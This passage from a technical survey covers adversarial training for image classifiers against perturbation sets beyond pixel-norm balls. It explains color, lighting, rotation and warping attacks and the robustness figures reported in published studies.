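# Adversarial training over parametric and perceptual perturbation sets

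## Adversarial training and the choice of perturbation set

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model using deliberately hard versions of its own training data. In image classification, a search procedure alters each training photograph to raise the model's error, within limits that the researcher sets, and the model then learns from the altered photograph under its original label. The method was developed as a defense against adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Fog, a blurred lens or heavy compression can also cause classifiers to fail. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that ordinary edits such as brightness changes and JPEG compression disturb large pretrained vision models too.

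Most adversarial training searches for adversarial examples only within a small region around each image, measured pixel by pixel. A darker sky, a tilted camera or falling snow moves an image far outside that region, even though a person could still label it easily. Newer work therefore defines the region based on such changes or on human perception.

### The min-max objective

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The image x is represented as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The output of f depends on adjustable weights θ. Training changes these weights to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is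 large when the classifier gives the correct label y little probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the unmodified training images.

Adversarial training also requires a perturbation set S(x), which contains the altered versions of x that the classifier must still label y. The threat model is the rule that fixes this set and its size. Researchers typically choose the set so that every member keeps the true label (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). If the set allowed changes that turned a cat into a dog, training would teach the classifier to call dogs cats. An adversarial example is a member x′ of S(x) that f labels wrongly.

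Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole procedure into one formula:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximization holds the weights fixed and searches for the member of S(x) with the highest loss. The outer minimization then changes the weights to lower the loss at that member. In practice, each training step runs the search on every image in a small batch, replaces the images with the results, and makes one ordinary update of the weights.

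The formula can cover attacks that no one has thought of yet, which a list of known attacks cannot. If the worst loss over S(x) is small, the loss at every other member is small too, so no allowed change can fool the classifier. But this guarantee covers only changes in S(x), and it holds only if the search found the worst member. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact answer is NP-hard for the standard sets even when the network has a single layer, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower.

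### Projected gradient descent in an Lp ball

The standard perturbation set is the Lp ball, S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}, where δ lists the changes to each of the 3,072 values and ε is the radius. The L∞ norm of δ is the size of the largest change. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. RobustBench, Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard, uses an L∞ radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Color values in common image files run from 0 to 255, so an L∞ radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps.

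Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual search inside the ball. For an L∞ ball it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
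4. Return to the allowed set: pull back any value that has drifted more than ε from the original, or that has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, and train on the image that results.

For an L2 ball, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer. The fast gradient sign method takes a single L∞ step of size ε. This requires little compute, but Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) warn in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that a network can learn to resist the single-step attack while remaining vulnerable to the multi-step one. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find images with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

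Step 4, which returns the perturbation to the allowed set, is trivial for a ball because clipping or rescaling the perturbation requires no search. For some of the sets in later sections, this step is a hard problem.

### Common corruptions, average case and worst case

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual test of robustness to changes that no attacker designed. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that imitate 15 types of image damage, each at five levels of severity. They created ImageNet-C by applying all 75 combinations to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for the small CIFAR-10 images.

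| Category | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The programs randomize the corruptions where they can, so each image gets its own fog cloud. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's error on each corruption type by the error of AlexNet, an early deep network, so that hard corruptions do not outweigh easy ones. Many later papers instead average the accuracy over types and severities; *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still does so with the same 15 types and five levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions because they meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions that are new to it. If a classifier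 has trained on simulated fog, its accuracy on the fog images of ImageNet-C does not measure this.

Adversarial tests choose image changes that fool the classifier, while corruption tests apply changes such as fog without regard to the classifier. Average-case accuracy is the share of randomly altered images that the classifier labels correctly. For worst-case accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the classifier is right on every member of its perturbation set, or at least on every member that a thorough search finds. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) describes the worst case as an adversary that searches the set exhaustively and the average case as a "lazy" adversary that draws from it at random.

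Worst-case accuracy on a perturbation set can never exceed average-case accuracy on the same set, and it can be much lower. Suppose that, for every test image, a classifier errs on one in a hundred of the possible fog clouds. Its average-case accuracy on fog is then 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero.

### A brightness change that leaves the ball

If none of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image exceeds 0.9, adding 0.1 to each makes the image somewhat lighter. A person would still name the same object immediately.

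The change to the lighter picture has an L∞ size of 0.1, or 25.5/255, more than three times the standard radius of 8/255. Its L2 size is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, which is eleven times the standard radius of 0.5 and more than five times a generous radius of 1. By both measures, the lighter picture lies well outside the set that adversarial training uses, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Enlarging the ball until it includes the brighter image is a poor remedy, because an L2 ball of radius 5.54 also admits every other change of that length. An adversary could turn ten pixels from black to white, which changes thirty values by 1 each and has an L2 size of about 5.48. An adversary could also add random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per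 value also has a typical length of 5.54 on such images.

A brightness change is described by a single number, and the ball does not reflect this. The change can be written as A(x, δ) = x + δ, with the same δ added everywhere and δ between −0.1 and 0.1. The lighter and darker versions of x then form a line segment in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Finding the worst version hardly requires PGD, since trying twenty evenly spaced values of δ would be enough.

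### Three ways to replace the ball

The line segment is the simplest case of a parametric perturbation set,

S(x) = {A(x, δ) : δ in Δ},

where A is a fixed transformation and Δ is the allowed region for its parameters. For a rotation, δ is an angle. For a snow effect it may be a list of brightness values for individual flakes. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, define a whole collection of attacks in this form, with an Lp bound on δ in place of one on the pixels. PGD carries over with little alteration as long as A is differentiable: the gradient passes back through the classifier and then through A, and the steps change δ. The ordinary Lp ball is itself a special case, as Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, observe, with A(x, δ) = x + δ and a separate entry in δ for every pixel value.

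No known formula turns a photograph of a sunny street into the same street in a snowstorm. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, therefore learn such transformations from examples. They train a generator g, a neural network that takes an image x and a short code z and returns an altered image, and define S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}. The norm bound applies to the code rather than to the pixels. This set can contain changes that no one can write as a formula, but its quality depends on the generator. If g renders snow badly, the classifier learns to handle badly rendered snow.

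The remaining option defines the perturbation set by a distance instead of a transformation. S(x) contains every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d approximates how different two images look to a person. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations, to try to cover all imperceptible changes without specifying them individually.

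Parametric and perceptual sets differ in their geometry. A formula with three parameters produces a surface of at most three dimensions in image space, and a generator with a short code similarly produces a low-dimensional surface. The surface can extend far beyond any usual Lp ball around x, but almost every small pixel change gives an image that is not on it. A perceptual set, like an Lp ball, contains small changes in every direction, and it extends further in directions where the distance function increases slowly.

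Each of these sets is wider than the usual ball in some respect, and training on one should help against the changes it contains. The central question is whether it also helps against changes outside the set. This matters in practice because developers seldom know in advance what their systems will meet. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Researchers test this with a held-out family, which is a kind of change, such as fog at all its strengths, that appears only in the evaluation. The held-out change may be optimized by an attacker or may be a random corruption, and robustness to one kind does not imply robustness to the other.

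### Why worst-case training might help with natural damage

Adversarial training would not obviously make a model more robust to fog or blur. Kireev and colleagues point out that common corruptions lie very far from the clean image in Lp distance, so they fall outside the balls used in training.

When the perturbation set contains the corruption, the loss on the corrupted input is at most the worst loss over the set. Making the worst loss small therefore also makes the average loss over random draws from the set small. Random augmentation trains on randomly chosen members of the set, most of which the classifier may already handle, whereas adversarial training searches for members that it does not.

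For damage outside the set, Ford and colleagues offer a geometric argument, easiest to follow for a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part has a standard deviation of just σ, however many pixels there are. If the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy images, the distance from the clean image to the boundary is

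d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. So a 1% error rate on noisy images 5.54 away implies an adversarial example more than twenty times closer.

The formula also implies that training against small worst-case changes can protect against large random ones. Suppose training pushes the boundary out to a distance of 0.5, the standard L2 radius. The error rate under the same noise then drops from one in a hundred to about three in ten million, even though the noisy images are eleven times farther from the originals than any perturbed image used in training.

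Noise is the favorable case because its direction is random and nearly all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. A brightness shift always has the same direction. If c is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the direction toward the boundary, the lighter image moves 5.54 × c toward the boundary and crosses a margin of 0.5 once c exceeds about 0.09. Small-ball training does not guarantee that c is below this value. Training on the brightness segment addresses the problem, but a linear classifier could fully satisfy that objective by making c zero, which would leave it no safer against noise, blur or any other change at right angles to the brightness direction.

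*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that the worst-case objective treats all perturbations alike and so tends to overcompensate for rare events. This may offset the possible gain on a corruption benchmark, which scores average performance. A one-in-a-million fog pattern barely affects that average, so a classifier that gives up some accuracy on ordinary images to classify it correctly may score lower.

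## Worst-case changes of color, hue and lighting

Attacks on color have from two to tens of thousands of parameters, more than a uniform brightness shift. Extra parameters give the adversary more ways to fool a classifier, but they also make the search harder and make it less likely that a real camera or lamp could produce the result.

### Shifting hue and saturation

Image files usually store a color as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). The HSV system describes the same color by its hue, which is a position on the color wheel, its saturation, or colorfulness, and its value, which is the largest of the three RGB amounts. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, add one number to the hue of every pixel and another to the saturation, and leave the value alone:

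h′ = (h + δ_H) mod 1,  s′ = clip(s + δ_S, 0, 1),  v′ = v.

Hue wraps around because the color wheel is a circle, while clipping holds saturation between 0 and 1. A hue shift of 0.5, half the wheel, turns a brick-red pixel with RGB values (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) into the blue (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). The largest change in any channel is 0.4, almost thirteen times the standard L∞ radius of 8/255.

Hosseini and Poovendran do not limit the hue shift. They justify this by the "shape bias" of human vision, which means that people name objects by shape more than by color, so a blue cat is still a cat. This justification is reasonable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but would fail for a classifier that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

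The search randomly draws a hue shift from the whole color wheel and a saturation shift from an interval whose width starts at zero and grows with each trial. It stops at the first misclassification or after 1,000 trials. It cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The first trial, which changes only the hue, succeeded on more than 14% of images. The L∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues did only slightly better, with accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4%.

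### One function for every color

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, object that hue shifts produce green skies and purple fields. Their attack, ReColorAdv, makes smaller changes but can treat different colors differently. It applies a single function f to every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

Here each xᵢ is the color of one pixel, given as three numbers. Two pixels that have the same color before the attack therefore have the same color after it, which preserves outlines and much of the shading.

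The attack stores f as a table. It lays a grid over the space of colors and gives each grid point g its own new color f(g). For a color between grid points, it takes a weighted average of the new colors at the eight corners of the surrounding cell (trilinear interpolation). Two conditions restrain f:

- **Size:** |f(g)ᵢ − gᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for each of the three color coordinates i, at every grid point.
- **Smoothness:** neighboring grid points should move in nearly the same way, so that if green gets lighter, yellow-green does too.

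Clipping enforces the first condition exactly. The second is difficult to enforce, so Laidlaw and Feizi turn it into a penalty and minimize

L_adv(f, x) + λ Σ_g Σ_g′ ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(g′) − g′)‖₂,

where g′ runs over the neighbors of g, λ is 0.05, and L_adv falls as a wrong class gains on the right one. Strictly speaking, then, the size bound alone defines the perturbation set, and the penalty steers the search toward its smoother members.

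In RGB the grid has 25 points per axis, spaced 1/24 apart, and ε is 0.1. A pixel with color (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) is at grid position (14.4, 7.2, 4.8). Its nearest corner is (14, 7, 5), which has weight 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 in the average. Suppose the search has moved that corner by (+0.10, −0.02, 0) and the other seven by (+0.08, −0.02, 0). The pixel's red value then rises by 0.384 × 0.10 + 0.616 × 0.08 ≈ 0.088, and its new color is about (0.688, 0.28, 0.20). On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is an increase of about 22 in red, whereas the standard L∞ ball allows a change of at most 8. Every other pixel with exactly the same original color changes in the same way.

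ReColorAdv's grid holds 25³ × 3 = 46,875 numbers, far more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. If the pixels of an image differ slightly in color, many fall into separate cells, and only the smoothness penalty discourages the attack from changing their colors independently. So the attack is less of a "global" recoloring than its formula suggests.

Laidlaw and Feizi prefer to run the attack in CIELUV, a color system that separates lightness from color and makes distances roughly match perceived differences. They use a coarser grid for lightness because a fine one sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple. With a bound of 0.06 on each rescaled coordinate, the attack cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet-32 from 92.2% to 3.0%. Converting every image to grayscale before classification did not help, since the attack can still change lightness. The accuracy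 of a network trained that way fell from 88.3% to 4.1%.

People notice the standard recoloring about as often as they notice the standard pixel noise. Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, for one second each. The workers called 42% of the recolored pairs different at the standard bound of 0.06 and 75% at 0.12, compared with 39% for L∞ noise of 8/255. But people can notice a change in tint long before it stops them from recognizing the object, and the label stays valid until then.

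### Color curves

Photo editors offer a more familiar tool, the color curve, which maps each input brightness of a channel to an output brightness. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, turned it into an attack. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal pieces and give each piece a parameter θ that sets how steeply the curve rises there. In the version from their longer paper, *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* (2020), a channel value x in the k-th piece becomes

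F(x) = [θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁ + (Kx − (k − 1)) θₖ] / (θ₁ + … + θ_K).

When all the parameters are equal, the image does not change. With K = 4 and the first parameter twice each of the others, applying the same curve to all three channels changes brick red (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) to a paler shade (0.68, 0.44, 0.32).

All the parameters are positive, so the curve always rises, and a pixel with more red than another still has more red afterward. Preserving this order does more to keep the picture recognizable than any limit on the size of the change. The attack keeps each parameter θ between 1/K and ε/K. With K = 64 and ε = 8, the settings for CIFAR-10, a curve can still push a value from about 0.26 to 0.74, a change fifteen times the L∞ radius.

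Preserving the ordering weakens the attack. *ALA* (2022), which changes lightness through a similar curve, reports a success rate about 10% below other attacks of its kind and attributes the gap to the requirement that the curve always rise. It then drops the requirement, arguing that people are insensitive to lightness and have no original image for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues searched by taking gradient steps on θ and clipping after each step. Random search was much weaker, even with ten times as many trials. Adding pieces to the curve made the gradient search stronger but the random search weaker. Hosseini and Poovendran could rely on random trials because they had only two numbers to search over.

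On CIFAR-10, the curve attack lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 7.1%. A second experiment, on ImageNet-style photographs, compared an ordinary edit with a worst-case one. Applying the Instagram filter "Nashville" to every image lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2%. Color curves chosen both to imitate that filter and to fool the classifier lowered it to 8.7%.

### Exposure, vignetting and relighting

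The attacks so far ignore where a pixel is. Light does not: it falls off toward the edge of a lens and comes from one side of a room. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, attack through vignetting, the darkening of a photograph toward its corners. They multiply the image by a mask built from a physical model of the camera. One factor in the mask is

A = 1 / (1 + (R/f)²)²,

where R is a pixel's distance from the image center and f is the focal length. A second factor, 1 − αR, adds further darkening with distance, and a third accounts for the tilt of the camera. Gradient steps adjust four numbers: the inverse of f, α and two tilt angles.

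With those four numbers the attack was weak, succeeding on 6% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the network, and on 22% to 34% of images in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Tian and colleagues then let the second factor vary freely from pixel to pixel, with a penalty that keeps the central region close to the physical formula. Success on CIFAR-10 rose to between 36% and 85%, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet fell from 66.06% to 19.72%. However, no lens darkens an image in an arbitrary pattern, and the mask that caused this large drop resembles pixel noise applied by multiplication.

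Other lighting attacks also trade off realism and strength. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) multiplies the pixels of retinal photographs by an adversarial exposure, then blends several exposures of the same image to keep the result natural, as photographers do with bracketed shots. *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (2021) optimizes the light falling on a face, and also trains a network to predict an adversarial light in a single step. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) optimizes several light sources at once against vision-language models. All three are primarily attack methods. Wong and Kolter's perturbation sets are learned, so they need no hand-written lighting formula.

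### What color training achieves against the same attack

Several of these groups also trained networks on their own attacks. Each row below compares a normally trained network with one trained on the attack.

| Training images | Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under the same attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue and saturation shifts (Hosseini and Poovendran) | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% → 89.9% | 5.7% → 69.1% |
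| ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi) | CIFAR-10 | 92.2% → 88.7% | 3.0% → 45.8% |
| ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 93.4% | 0.4% → 65.0% |
| ReColorAdv at twice the bound (Laidlaw and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% → 92.0% | 0.4% → 81.2% |
| ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | 89.1% → 90.1% | 2.4% → 69.3% |
| Color curves (Zhao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 95.6% → 87.2% | 7.1% → 54.0% |

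Adversarial training clearly improves robustness to the family of changes used in training, and it can do so with little loss of clean accuracy. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, such training lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by one point on ImageNet-100, while L∞ training lowered it by eight and seven points, respectively.

Hosseini and Poovendran, in the first row, trained on random shifts and searched for bad ones only at test time, so their method is not strictly adversarial training. Random draws cover a two-parameter set fairly well, so training without a search hurts less there than it would for a curve with 64 pieces.

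The second and third rows use the same attack but differ by almost twenty points. Laidlaw and Feizi took a trained ResNet-32 and continued training it on batches that were half clean images. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a larger network, a ResNet-50, for twice as many epochs. The score also depends on the strength of the attack, and Laidlaw and Feizi's network fell from 50.2% to 45.8% when the attack ran for 300 steps instead of 100. Their network did worse against recoloring than one trained by TRADES, a variant of L∞ adversarial training, which scored 59.2%. In the later experiments TRADES did worse, at 60.6% against 65.0%, so the weak early result probably reflects the training recipe more than the perturbation set.

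Doubling the training bound while keeping the test attack at its original size raised accuracy against that attack from 65.0% to 81.2% and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.4 points. Laidlaw and colleagues conjecture that training on a wider range of changes helps robustness carry over to new images. Another possible reason is that their search ran for 10 steps in training and 200 in testing, so the training images probably fell short of the worst ones inside the bound, and a larger bound would make up for that. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Either way, a developer who wants robustness to recoloring of a given size should consider training on larger changes.

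Robustness falls when the attack exceeds the bound used in training. On ImageNet-100, doubling the size of the test attack raised its success rate from 30.8% to 71.1% against a classifier trained on recoloring.

Color changes also fall into different families. Training on color curves raised the accuracy of Zhao and colleagues' network from 7.4% to 42.4% against *ColorFool* (2019), an attack that recolors whole regions such as sky or vegetation. Against ReColorAdv, accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to ReColorAdv's more localized changes, an explanation consistent with the size of ReColorAdv's grid. Their network did no better than an undefended one against ordinary pixel noise.

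### From synthetic color to real light

All the accuracies in the table come from digitally edited photographs. None of these studies trained a classifier on worst-case color changes and then tested it on photographs of the same objects under different real lighting.

The nearest experiment, in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026), tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. The researchers used a simulator to search for harmful spotlight settings, then aimed a real colored lamp at a real arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball, as instructed. The undefended model succeeded in 78.8% of trials under normal light and 21.3% under the lamp.

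Watanabe and colleagues first trained on images with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Hue ranged over the whole color wheel. Under normal light, success on the two-ball task dropped to 48.8%, about what a robot would score if it grasped well but picked a ball at random, and 90% of the failures were grasps of the wrong ball. In simulation, a model trained this way did as well on grayscale images as on color ones, so it had learned to ignore color. Hosseini and Poovendran's training also covers the whole color wheel, but a model that ignored color would lose little accuracy on CIFAR-10, because few of the dataset's labels depend on color.

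The second attempt kept the other changes but left the hue unchanged. The success rate rose to 95.0% under normal light and 88.8% under the lamp. The same training raised a second, larger model's success rate under the lamp from 18.8% to 55.0%, though that model often confused the two colors even in normal light.

These results are encouraging because the lamp shone red, green or blue, while the training images never shifted in hue. The cameras corrected their white balance automatically, which may explain some of the success. Watanabe and colleagues state a min-max objective but replace the inner maximization with random draws because a real search would take too much computation, so the training was not truly worst-case.

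## Worst-case rotations, shifts and warps

Spatial attacks move the contents of an image, unlike attacks on color and lighting, which leave every outline in place. They either move the whole image rigidly or warp it. A rigid move takes only three numbers to describe, so researchers can search the possible moves almost exhaustively, while a warp can take thousands.

### Rotating and shifting the whole image

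Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by an angle θ about its center and then shift it by δu pixels horizontally and δv pixels vertically. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the center, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

For example, if a pixel is ten places to the right of the center, a 30° rotation moves it to (8.66, 5), and a shift of three pixels to the right then moves it to (11.66, 5).

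Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image width, which is three pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They fill the areas this leaves empty with black. Gradient steps often get stuck, so the main attack tries every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels all 775 versions correctly.

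Even random moves lowered the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 92.6% to 60.9%, and the grid search lowered it to 2.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 63.4% under random moves and 31.4% under the grid search. Rotation lowered accuracy more than shifting did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 24.7% under the worst rotation alone and 66.2% under the worst shift alone. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) notes that convolutional networks gain some tolerance of shifts from pooling, which summarizes neighboring values, but remain highly sensitive to rotation and scale. Standard training also includes randomly shifted crops, and without them worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 16.5%.

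The classifier fails even when no part of the image leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off, and the grid search still lowered accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Training on L∞ noise did not solve the problem either. It left 6.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where ordinary training left 26.0%.

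### Random moves and the worst of ten

The simplest remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried worst-of-ten training, which roughly approximates the inner maximization. For each training image, they drew ten random transformations, ran the network on all ten results, and trained on the one with the highest loss. This made training take about six times as long.

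In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a ResNet-32 and added a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities for the transformed image differ from those for the original.

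| Training images | Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under the grid search, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves (Engstrom and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% → 90.0% | 2.8% → 58.9% |
| Worst of ten (Engstrom and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 92.6% → 91.3% | 2.8% → 69.2% |
| Random moves (Engstrom and colleagues) | ImageNet | 76.0% → 66.0% | 31.4% → 32.9% |
| Worst of ten (Engstrom and colleagues) | ImageNet | 76.0% → 76.1% | 31.4% → 52.8% |
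| Worst of ten (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% → 91.8% | 9.5% → 71.2% |
| Random moves with KL penalty (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% → 89.3% | 9.5% → 73.5% |
| Worst of ten with KL penalty (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 92.1% → 90.4% | 9.5% → 77.5% |

On CIFAR-10, training on random transformations recovered most of the lost accuracy, and training on the worst of ten added about ten points. On ImageNet, random transformations barely improved worst-case accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by ten points, while worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy. It is not obvious why random transformations hurt clean accuracy so much more, since both methods train the network only on transformed images.

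Training on random transformations with the penalty did slightly better than training on the worst of ten without it, so a network can get much of the benefit of worst-case search from being trained to answer consistently. Adding the search to the penalty still gained four points. Yang and colleagues found that drawing twenty transformations instead of ten brought little further gain and took about three times as long.

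At test time, Engstrom and colleagues had the network classify several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each image and took the most common answer. Combined with worst-of-ten training, this vote raised accuracy under the grid search further, to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

Making a classifier robust to rigid moves does not have to lower its clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues consider perturbations that come from a group of transformations, as rotations do, and assume that all versions of an image share a label. They prove that, with unlimited data, a classifier that minimizes the worst-case loss also minimizes the ordinary loss. Their experiments on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits that naturally appear at various angles, are consistent with the theory. Worst-of-ten training raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 95.5% to 96.0%, and accuracy under the grid search from 18.9%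 to 90.4%.

Engineers can also design the network itself to tolerate a known transformation. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) found that the worst whole-pixel shift reduced the ImageNet accuracy of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, from 82.0% to 70.9%. They redesigned the network so that its internal features shift with the image, partly by filtering out fine detail before each reduction in resolution. The new network scored 81.8% on clean images and 81.3% under the worst shift without adversarial training, though it needs more computation. The shifts in this test wrapped around, so pixels leaving one side reappeared on the other.

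### Bending the image

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduces stAdv, an attack that lets every pixel move by its own amount. It assigns each pixel i of the new image a displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) to the place in the original image where that pixel gets its color. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attack adjusts 2,048 numbers.

The displacement usually points to a place between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

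x′ᵢ = Σ_q x_q (1 − |uᵢ + Δuᵢ − u_q|) (1 − |vᵢ + Δvᵢ − v_q|),

where q runs over those four pixels and (u_q, v_q) is the position of each.

Suppose the pixel at (10, 12) has the displacement (0.3, −0.6). It takes its color from (10.3, 11.4), which lies between columns 10 and 11 and between rows 11 and 12. The four weights are:

- (10, 11): 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- (11, 11): 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- (10, 12): 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
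- (11, 12): 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

If a vertical edge runs between the columns, with brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right, the new value is 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.41. The pixel's old value was 0.2, so a move of less than one pixel has changed it by 0.21, more than six times the standard L∞ radius of 8/255. If all four pixels had the same color, the move would have changed nothing. Warps therefore mainly change pixels near edges, and Xiao and colleagues found that the displacements were usually largest near the edges of the main object.

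Unrestricted displacements could scramble the picture, so the attack minimizes L_adv + τ L_flow. The first term falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong class that the attacker has chosen. The second penalizes neighboring pixels that move differently:

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √[(Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²],

where q runs over the neighbors of p, and τ is 0.05. ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty, described earlier, is modeled on this one. Shifting the whole image by the same amount costs nothing under this formula, however large the shift.

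The warping attack succeeded on 99.6% of attempts against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32. Against a version trained on L∞ noise, it succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% for two attacks that change pixel values directly. The warps are also hard to see. Xiao and colleagues showed crowd workers a warped photograph beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference.

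The Elastic attack, from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adapts the method to larger images. It replaces the smoothness penalty with a blur:

x′(i, j) = x((i, j) + V(i, j)),  V = G ∗ W,  ‖W(i, j)‖∞ ≤ ε.

W is a freely chosen field of displacement vectors, and G ∗ W is that field after smoothing with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors around it. For 224 by 224 pixel images, the kernel covers 25 by 25 pixels and has a standard deviation of about 3. The attack adjusts W, and clipping is enough to keep it within its bound.

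Smoothing lets neighboring pixels move together but suppresses jitter. If all the vectors near a pixel are the same, averaging preserves their length. If each component is instead +ε or −ε at random, the components mostly cancel, and a typical smoothed component is only about 0.09ε in size.

### How pixel norms mismeasure movement

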